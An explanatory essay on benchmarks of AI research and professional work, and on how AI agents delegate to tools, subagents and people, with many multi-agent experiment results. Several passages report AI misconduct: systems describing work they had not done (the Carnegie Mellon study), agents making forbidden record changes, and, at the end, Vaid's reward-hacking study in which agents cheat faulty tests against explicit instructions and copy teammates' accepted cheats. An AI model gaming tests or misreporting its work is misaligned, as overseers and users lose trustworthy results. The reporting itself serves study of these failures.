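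A third test falls in between. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models to propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them before anyone ran them. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices were better than random picks, but not clearly better than the first experiment on the list. The models could produce good ideas but had trouble telling which were the best.

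Epoch's index cannot separate these abilities. Before December 2025, each doubling of models' efficiency in TasteVal came with a gain of about 16 points on the index. Since then, each doubling has come with a gain of fewer than 5 points. Over the same period, many leading models continued to score close to chance on TASTE. Someone who knew only that the index had risen ten points could not have predicted either result.

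If a laboratory took the obvious approach of letting people choose the projects and AI run the experiments, people would still be a weak link. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from another Epoch test, which show that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

One of TASTE's creators also doubted that training would easily fix the weakness. In a discussion of *TASTE*, this researcher wrote that it was unclear whether progress on one test of hard-to-check research would carry over to others, and that if it carried over easily, models would probably already be much stronger.

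### One deliverable or a whole project

Tests on paid work measure only the finished product, so they don't depend on which mental abilities matter. The two best-known tests give very different impressions of how close AI is to replacing professionals.

GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to nurses. Each task requires a single deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and comes with the instructions and files needed to make it. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83%.

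Later scores are harder to compare with these. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's November 2026 benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra included an internal second version of GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs another version, in which an AI judge ranks models against one another instead of against professionals.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects in fields including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent has to complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. A project counts as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

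When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the supporting software, which the Center upgraded at the same time. Fable 5 has since had two successors, so today's best models would probably score above 16.1%.

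| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | one deliverable | a whole freelance project |
| Average time for a professional | about 7 hours | about 25 hours |
| Best score at launch | 48% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83% (March 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

More recent evidence also suggests that AI is not yet ready to replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. This was a small test at one research organisation, and the people who would use the work set the standard. The results are therefore less useful for predicting what other employers would find, but the test is more realistic than one whose grader has no use for the work.

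### Why whole projects go worse

An AI system that does most parts of a job well can still fail at most whole jobs, because one bad part can ruin a project, as in the O-ring theory. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client accepts it only if all ten are right, and the AI has the same chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. If that chance is 69%, the AI completes about 2.5% of projects. If it rises to 83%, the AI completes about 16%.

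Ten is an arbitrary number, and errors in real projects are not independent. A mistake in the floor plan of a house will also spoil the 3D model and the cost estimate. But an agent that works on a project for hours has time to find and correct its mistakes.

The Remote Labor Index also tests different kinds of work from GDPval. Many of its freelance projects involve images, video, sound or 3D models, while GDPval relies more on written documents and spreadsheets. GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for vision in the table of mental abilities, compared with 10 for reading and writing. An agent could therefore do worse on the Remote Labor Index even if its projects were as short as GDPval's tasks. To separate the effects of length and kind of work, researchers would have to test short and long versions of the same kind of work.

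GDPval's tasks also start after someone has decided what document the client needs and gathered the files. In an ordinary job, an employee often has to do that first, and the tax test shows how badly agents can perform when they must find the problems themselves.

An AI system should not need to score 100% on either test to count as human-level. If two equally good professionals did the same projects, each would win about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. By that standard, GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval is above the level of the human experts, while the 16.1% score on the Remote Labor Index is still far below it.

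### Is the gap closing?

The gap between the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has shrunk as a ratio but grown in percentage points. The best GDPval score was about 19 times the best Remote Labor Index score in the launch results and about five times in the later results, while the difference grew from about 45 to 67 percentage points.

Whole-project scores could rise quickly from here. In the ten-part example, raising the success rate on each part from 83% to 90% would more than double the share of completed projects, from 16% to 35%. Raising the success rate to 99% would bring that share to 90%, but this last step is hard because the AI would have to make only a tenth as many errors.

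Some large weaknesses have also begun to shrink. Fable 5.2 can control physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it had no training for. According to the Anthropic announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If general models keep catching up with specialised ones, they will need to delegate less to those systems.

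Even without such improvements, help with a few parts of a project could make a large difference. Both tests of paid work count a project with one serious flaw as a failure, although a client might pay someone to fix it. In the ten-part example, an AI that gets each part right 83% of the time completes 16% of projects alone. If a person or another system fixed one failed part in each project, the share would rise to about 47%. If most of the failures involved the same kind of work, such as 3D modelling, one specialised helper might be enough.

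But somebody has to find the failed part first, and the AI system's own account may not help. Inc. Russia reports on a Carnegie Mellon University study in which nine AI systems were given 15 open scientific problems from experts at American national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the experts' conditions. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, in most cases because the AI described work it had not done. The exact count is uncertain because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the systems tested, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But if anything like that share of reports is unreliable, a helper would have to check the work directly to know which part to redo.

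## How an AI system hands work to tools, other models and people

A language model that calls a chess engine can do jobs that neither does well alone, such as writing commentary on a game. The engine finds far better moves than any person could, but it can't explain them. Language models are trained on a huge amount of writing about chess and can explain it fluently, though most of them play badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), it ended about level with the engine Stockfish at a setting of 2200, a strong player's rating, although it only had to choose from a list of candidate moves.

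### One request to a chess engine

Suppose a player sends a language model the moves of a game she lost as White and asks where she went wrong. The model first splits the job into finding the bad move, working out what she should have played, and explaining the difference. It then decides which parts to hand over and where to send them. Another language model would probably be just as weak at chess, so a chess engine is the better choice for the first two parts. The model writes the explanation itself.

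The model sends the request as a tool call. In *Orchestral AI*, Roman and Roman (2026) describe how this works in their software for building agents. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and inputs. The model cannot run the engine itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies the inputs, such as the position and the number of moves to list. Ordinary software checks the inputs, runs the engine, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

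The software can also stop a request before it runs. Orchestral can sort commands into those that run automatically, those that need the user's approval and those it refuses. Asking for approval is the simplest way for an AI system to hand a decision to a person. Analysing a chess position is harmless, but the player would want to approve a command that deleted her saved games.

Tools can fill smaller gaps too. The benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives the model tools that show the board and list the legal moves, so it doesn't have to work these out from memory.

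The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications and tools a common way to connect. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a uniform interface across software frameworks and model providers. A programmer could therefore connect a chess engine to MCP once instead of writing a separate connection for each company's AI. But the model still has to call the engine at the right time and send it the right query.

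### What the model must still know about chess

If the model copies the position incorrectly, the engine will accurately analyze the wrong position. To explain why a move failed, the model may also have to try an alternative move and ask the engine about the resulting position.

The AI system then has to interpret the reply. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the chess engine Lc0, which returns lines such as "Nc2: P=0.34, +0.12". This means that Lc0 initially gives the knight move a probability of 34% and estimates a small advantage, but the line includes no explanation of why the move is good.

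Researchers trained several versions of a language model on six chess tasks. One version had no chess engine, and another received the engine's answers as text. A third received the text and a translation of the engine's internal state, the numbers its neural network computes to produce an answer. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | No engine | Text only | Text and internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
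| Predict a human player's move (% correct) | 34 | 45 | 53 |
| Estimate a puzzle's difficulty (correlation) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Estimate how interesting a puzzle is (correlation) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Comment on a game (AI judge's score) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The engine's text helped with three of these tasks but was almost useless for judging how interesting a puzzle is. Harini S I and colleagues call the loss from putting the engine's knowledge into words "verbalization debt". The text was only a short list of moves and numbers, so a fuller report might have lost less. Passing on the internal state avoids some of the loss but requires access to the internals of both systems, which users of most commercial models don't have.

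The model also has to ignore the engine when its answer doesn't suit the task. Beginners often miss the best move, so the engine's choice is a poor prediction of their play. The text-only version still followed the engine's first choice in 62% to 76% of cases, whatever the task. When predicting human moves, the version with the internal state most often consulted the engine and then chose a different move.

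### Handing work to another agent

A subagent can carry out many steps and use its own tools. It usually starts with a separate context that contains only what the orchestrator sends. This keeps a long search from filling the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator may leave out something the subagent needs.

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that can only delegate or give its final answer. Its delegation command, `delegate_task`, has four main fields. The last column shows how an orchestrator might fill them in for the chess job.

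| Field | What it contains | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| `task_instruction` | a specific subtask | find the first move that turned an even position into a losing one |
| `context` | relevant findings so far | the moves of the game, and that the player had White |
| `model` | the model that will do the work | a cheap one, because the engine does the hard part |
| `tools` | the tools the subagent may use | the chess engine only |

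The subagent works separately and returns a short summary, any files it produced, and any error messages. In the version for software tasks, it also lists what it tried without success so the next subagent doesn't repeat it. When a subagent reports that it has finished, the orchestrator is instructed to check that claim against the original task before accepting it.

Ruan and colleagues tested how much context to pass on, using 50 questions that require research with tools. They report success rates of 86% with no context, 84% with full context and 96% with selected context, although their results by difficulty level imply 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context did best in both sets of figures, but by only four or five questions.

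One question was how many of the twelve zodiac animals in a set at New York's Metropolitan Museum have a visible hand. The orchestrator first guessed at the catalogue numbers and sent a subagent to the wrong ones. The subagent reported that these were unrelated works, which let the orchestrator correct its guess and rule them out in its next instruction. A later subagent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's sleeves covered its hands, and the orchestrator passed this on to the next subagent. The orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts that cost about $3.

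Choosing a model for each subtask is called routing. The orchestrator receives a price list and an instruction to use cheaper models for simple tasks. When it could choose models freely, it answered 72% of the questions at an average cost of $0.70, compared with 80% at $0.79 when every subagent used Gemini 3 Flash. Rewriting its instructions based on earlier results raised the free-choice score to 75% and cut the cost to $0.57.

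Finally, the orchestrator has to combine the results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and had an AI judge score each part of the process. The models were better at splitting and assigning work than at combining the helpers' work, so an orchestrator can choose good helpers and still produce a poor final answer.

### From fixed routes to trained orchestrators

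MRKL, a 2022 design, combined a language model with specialised modules, such as a calculator, and a router that chose among them. Toolformer, a 2023 model, learned to insert tool calls into its own text where the results helped it predict the words that followed. HuggingGPT, from the same year, used ChatGPT to split up a request, choose specialised models from their descriptions, and combine their outputs.

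More recently, the Chinese company Moonshot used rewards for good results to train its model Kimi K2.5 to delegate. The launch announcement describes teams of up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls, with no roles fixed in advance. In one demonstration, the model assigned 32 subagents to 32 videos of a computer game, totaling 24 hours, and built a web page from their reports.

According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), orchestrators in training tend to end up doing everything themselves. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating subagents, and another for subtasks that the subagents finish, because the first reward alone would encourage the model to create pointless subagents. Both added rewards shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

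Moonshot also limits the time a team can take, measured as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round. If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents that work for ten steps each, the round counts as 11 steps instead of 101. If one of them takes 60 steps, the round counts as 61. The orchestrator therefore gains little from creating more subagents unless it divides the work evenly.

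Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of them made the mistake. Such a team can save time and keep each agent's context short, but it adds few new abilities because its members are nearly identical. To cover a serious weakness, the orchestrator needs access to a different kind of system, such as a chess engine, or to a person. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the best-documented industrial example of trained orchestration it surveys, but notes that outsiders could not reproduce the full training from what Moonshot has published.

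### When delegation is worth the cost

An AI system should delegate a task if the expected value of the result, after all costs, is higher than if it did the task itself:

q × V − (cost of instructing + helper's fee + cost of checking) > p × V − cost of doing it alone

V is the value of a correct result, q is the chance that the helper gets it right, and p is the chance that the system gets it right alone.

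Suppose a correct analysis is worth $20. An AI system working alone is right 60% of the time and spends $1, so the expected value is 0.6 × 20 − 1 = $11. A specialist is right 90% of the time and charges $2. Writing the instructions costs another $0.50, and checking the result costs $1.50. Delegating is worth 0.9 × 20 − 4 = $14, so the system should delegate.

If the analysis were worth only $5, working alone would be worth $2 and delegating only $0.50. The two options would be worth the same if the analysis were worth $10. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this kind of threshold a "complexity floor", below which a task is too simple or unimportant to justify the overhead of delegating.

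The rule depends on accurate estimates. If vague instructions reduced the specialist's success rate to 75%, delegating the $20 analysis would be worth $11, no better than working alone. Overconfidence is just as costly. A system that wrongly believed it was right 95% of the time would expect to earn $18 alone, so it would keep the work and earn only $11 on average.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer is worth nothing but does no damage. If each wrong answer did $20 of damage, working alone would be worth $3 and delegating $12, so the advantage of delegating would grow from $3 to $9.

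### How errors compound

The arithmetic of the ten-part project also applies to a chain of delegated steps. Without checks, a chain of twenty steps that are each 95% reliable succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% reliability per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Checking each step and fixing four out of five mistakes before the next one would raise each step's reliability from 95% to 99%.

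As in those projects, one early mistake can spoil many later steps. For example, many agents replace a conversation with a summary when it gets too long. Zhu and colleagues warn that errors in these summaries go unnoticed and compound, and that the agent can't recover from them once the original text is gone. If a summary leaves out whether the chess player was White or Black, the agent could explain her opponent's mistakes instead of hers.

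A check also catches few errors if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) raises this problem with language models that judge chess commentary, which have the same gaps in chess knowledge as the models they judge. The proposed solution is to break the commentary into single claims and check the factual ones with an engine and the rules of the game where possible.

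### Authority, trust and responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear roles and a basis for trust.

They recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask requires. A subagent that analyses one chess game might get read-only access to that game and no access to the player's email. For risky work, permission should expire when the task ends, and in some cases a person should have to approve it first. These restrictions limit the damage if an attacker takes over one subagent.

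They define reputation as an agent's public record and trust as the delegator's own belief that the agent will do a particular task as intended. A good record isn't always enough, because an agent could build one by accepting only easy tasks. An orchestrator might therefore trust a subagent to look up a chess opening but not to spend the player's money.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when the agents given a task delegate parts of it in turn. If agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the task to C, B has to check C's work and answer to A for it. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that follows or stop and ask the person in charge for new authority. They also want agents to question ambiguous requests, since an agent that accepts any permitted instruction can pass a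 misunderstanding down the whole chain.

Another of their rules is to keep splitting a task until someone can check each part. This works well for software that has tests, but checking each part can miss some qualities that only the whole has. For example, every sentence of a chess commentary can be true even if the commentary misses the reason the player lost. In the study by Harini S I and colleagues, twelve skilled players rated the text-only version's commentary 3.2 out of 5 on average for accuracy but only 2.5 for insight.

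Tomašev and colleagues don't test their framework, so it is unclear how much overhead its checks and contracts would add in practice. They warn that people who delegate all their routine work may lose the skill to judge the results, and that an organisation might include a person in the chain merely to take the blame. To maintain people's skills, they suggest occasionally giving them tasks that an AI system could have done.

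### Which weaknesses can delegation cover?

Delegation works best for weaknesses such as arithmetic, chess calculation and looking up facts, because the system can easily recognise these tasks and describe them briefly, and the helper is either very reliable or easy to check. The developer can also make the handoff automatic, so that it doesn't depend on the model recognising the task.

Weaknesses that affect delegation itself are much harder to cover. A system that can't tell that a task is beyond its abilities will never ask for help. A fixed rule, such as always sending chess positions to a chess engine, solves this only for weaknesses the developer already knows about. A second system could monitor the first, but it would need a good idea of where the first one fails. Likewise, a system that misunderstands what the user wants will pass the misunderstanding on to every helper.

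A system that can't judge a result can still use a helper with a strong record on that kind of task, or one whose mistakes soon become obvious, as when a program fails its tests. Neither kind of helper is usually available for business strategy, so the system has no good way to choose between two advisers who disagree. It could ask a person with better judgement, but that person would then be making the decision.

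## Experiments on whether delegation helps

Researchers test whether delegation helps by giving the same model the same tasks with and without a helper. The test is fair only if both versions can use similar amounts of computation, because most systems do better when they can make more attempts.

### The same model with better software

In the chess experiments by Harini S I and colleagues, the engine gave the language model an ability it lacked. Software that only helps a model remember its own work can matter even more.

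ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without rules or a stated goal, so an AI system has to work out both by trying things. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted setup also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model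 didn't have to work out the same things again.

The effect was even larger for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% when the official software discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The "tripled" in that title presumably refers to a different baseline, since 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%.

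François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts results that use settings any customer can turn on, but not results that use software built for the test. This standard is also sensible for predicting who gets the work, since an employer would turn those settings on. But no second system contributed skill here. Some apparent weaknesses of AI models come from the software around them, and better software can remove these without delegation.

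### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one kind of team, an orchestrator directed the subagents and checked their work. In another, agents worked independently and the software simply joined their answers. In the other two, agents debated as equals, with or without an orchestrator. Every agent had the same tools and instructions, and Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

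| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The changes are relative. For example, an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, which is practically no difference.

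Financial analysis splits easily into subtasks. One agent can read news about regulation while another searches company filings and a third studies a firm's operations. The orchestrator combines what they find. An agent working alone tended to go through these sources one at a time and cover none of them in depth.

The steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on one another. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used much of its budget on messages about work that hardly needed doing.

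With these messages, a team with an orchestrator took about 28 turns on average, compared with about 7 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, and it predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own part of the work.

The experiment's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checks the work. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already fails about half the time. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Checking still helped, since factual errors fell by about 23% on average in teams where members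 checked one another or an orchestrator checked their work, and rose by about 5% in independent teams.

The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Today's models would probably do much better at all six tasks, but the difference between divisible and sequential work should remain, because it comes from the tasks.

### Giving one agent the same budget

Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system is often cited as evidence for teams. It reported a large gain over a single agent, but such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary chat. A team may do better just because it uses more computing. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and someone can recognise a correct answer. Five agents that each try once will find a solution 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the time, and so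 will one agent that tries five times.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. Each question required combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. In one kind of team, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked through them in order, and another agent combined the results. In another, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

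| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Team working in sequence | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 38% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% | 42% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only at the smallest budget, which is too small for any useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and it usually used fewer tokens.

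Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about the answer. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that made perfect use of C would do at least as well as a team that had only M.

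Real models don't make perfect use of their input. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent still did better than the team that worked in sequence, but at 70% the team did better, probably because working in steps helped it ignore the random words. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed. But in 23 of its 124 losses, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning and was missing from its final reply. This fits SwarmBench's finding that orchestrators are worse at combining results than at assigning work.

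Unequal computing can explain some of the conflicting results about teams, but not all of them. Kim and colleagues controlled computing less tightly than Tran and Kiela, letting teams take more turns than single agents, so extra computing may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis. But the teams also took more turns in Minecraft and did much worse. The type of task matters too, and Tran and Kiela's linked questions are more like the Minecraft tasks than the financial ones. Tran and Kiela also gave their agents no tools and used models from 2025 or earlier, although their result held in a shorter test with several versions of Gemini.

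### With a customer in the conversation

Many companies use AI agents to serve customers, who may leave out important details or ask for things the rules forbid. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested teams of agents in this setting. It used about 7,950 simulated conversations at an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another AI model playing the customer.

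The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy, all using the same model. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent typically needed. Even so, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was about 30 percentage points.

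Most of this loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for the three combinations where the single agent was weakest, the team tied in two and lost in the third. In one of the ties, it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Dividing the roles also did not prevent the mistakes it was meant to prevent. Single agents made a forbidden change to the records and then failed the task in 55 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 43 for the teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

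These results also test Kim and colleagues' proposed rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so under the rule, a team should have helped. Instead, the team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 percentage points. The evidence for the rule was already weak, because the statistical effect behind it disappears when Kim and colleagues correct for having only six benchmarks.

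The team had a serious design fault, however. The orchestrator didn't have descriptions of the database agent's tools, so 13% of its orders to change a record named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. When the orchestrator was given the descriptions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. They also used small or older models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The result is therefore strong evidence that a badly briefed team can be much worse than one agent, but weaker evidence about well-designed teams.

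### Do models delegate the right tasks?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when a team would work on a task. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let the model decide for each of 166 workplace tasks, such as preparing a presentation about recent research. Annotators judged that subagents would help with 89 of them and that a single agent was efficient enough for the other 77.

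The table shows how often five of the eight models failed to delegate when they should have, and how often they delegated when they didn't need to.

| Model | Missed opportunities | Unnecessary delegation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 94% | 101% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 30% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 17% | 67% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80% | 9% | 89% |

The sum is useful because a model that delegated at random would score about 100% however often it delegated. For example, one that delegated 70% of tasks would miss 30% of the opportunities and delegate 70% of the other tasks unnecessarily. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than random, and even the best models scored much closer to random than to perfect. The annotators may have misjudged some tasks, but probably not enough to explain these scores.

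Access to subagents usually raised costs, by between $0.10 and $4.20 a task. It increased the share of tasks Qwen3.8-Max solved by 10 percentage points, for an extra $1 a task. Kimi K3 also gained 10 points while its cost fell by $0.40 a task, although it ran on software made by its own developer, Moonshot. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer tasks with subagents and cost more.

Better judgement about when to delegate would not necessarily make the work more accurate. For each task, Ding and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the annotators' plan for when to create subagents and what each should do. The model then missed only 2% of the opportunities to delegate and delegated unnecessarily 1% of the time. Of the tasks it delegated, it solved about as many as it did when working alone. By the researchers' formulas, the tasks it solved took about 13% fewer steps, counting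 simultaneous steps once, and cost about 3.2 times as much.

This makes sense because the subagents used the same model as the main agent, and the annotators had planned mainly for parallel work and for keeping long searches out of the main agent's context. Three copies that each search one database will finish sooner than one copy that searches all three, but they are unlikely to find anything it couldn't.

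Ding and colleagues also compared every task with and without access to subagents, for all eight models. The models did better with access in 625 cases and worse in 703. But in 559 of these 1,328 cases the main agent didn't create any subagents, so something else must have caused the difference, such as the changed instructions or chance. Simply comparing results with and without access can therefore easily make subagents seem responsible for improvements they didn't cause.

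### Copies and specialists

Copies of the same model can't solve a problem that the model can never solve. In the earlier example, five attempts raised the success rate from 40% to 92% because each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success. If the model instead always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the others, any number of copies will still solve 40%. A different system that can solve half of the remaining problems would raise the total to 70%.

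Telling copies to play different roles doesn't make them specialists in this sense. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned teams of this kind into a single agent by writing each role into its instructions. For example, one agent split up a mathematics problem, solved it and checked the answer in a single reply, where the team had used a separate agent for each step. The single agent scored 92% on mathematics, compared with 94% for the team, and 88% on linked questions, compared with 84%, while using about half as many tokens. In a third test, on programming, both scored 100%, but Li checked only that the code was valid, not that it worked. The tests also used GPT-4o mini, a model that is badly out of date.

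Li's conditions for replacing a team with one agent are more useful than the scores. The team's agents must use the same model, share all their information and be able to work in sequence. One agent can't fully replace a team whose members have different abilities or private information, or one that needs its members to work independently, as when several agents answer separately and someone picks the best.

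The data processing inequality has the same limit. It applies when agents write their messages using only what the single agent could see. A chess engine's evaluation contains information from the engine's calculations, so the inequality doesn't rule out a model with an engine beating the model alone.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed different language models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. But the models differed more in overall strength than in what they were good at, so most mixed teams just had a weaker model in place of a strong one.

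In the mixed teams, the subagents' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. With Google's and OpenAI's models, mixing weak and strong agents under an orchestrator lowered the score, but a weak orchestrator lowered it less than weak subagents did. This is some evidence that an orchestrator need not be the best at any part of the work.

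None of these team experiments gave an agent a helper with a very different ability, so their mostly negative results are evidence against paying for extra copies, not against the claim that an AI system can make up for a weakness by delegating to a specialist. Researchers could test that claim by giving an agent a specialist helper for tasks it often fails, then comparing it with the same agent spending the same money on more attempts. The chess experiments come closest to this test and found clear benefits, but chess is one of the easiest weaknesses to cover by delegating.

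Finding the right specialist could become difficult. Li gave models between 5 and 200 skills to choose from. They chose well up to a certain number of skills and much worse beyond it, especially when several skills had similar descriptions. Sorting the skills into categories helped.

### How teams go wrong

A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which AI teams fail. They fall into three groups: unclear or ignored instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. The orchestrator that ordered its database agent to use nonexistent tools is an example of agents working at cross purposes. Poor checking was especially damaging in MS-Eval. A subagent's mistake made it into the final result and caused the failure in more than half of the tasks that a model solved alone but failed with access to subagents.

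Agents can also copy one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

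When Vaid had agents using GPT-5.6 Luna work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of all submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents may have taken the acceptance as permission, and some said so in their written reasoning. In one experiment, telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. But the record also showed agents how to cheat, which would explain why many copied cheats marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer read each submission, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

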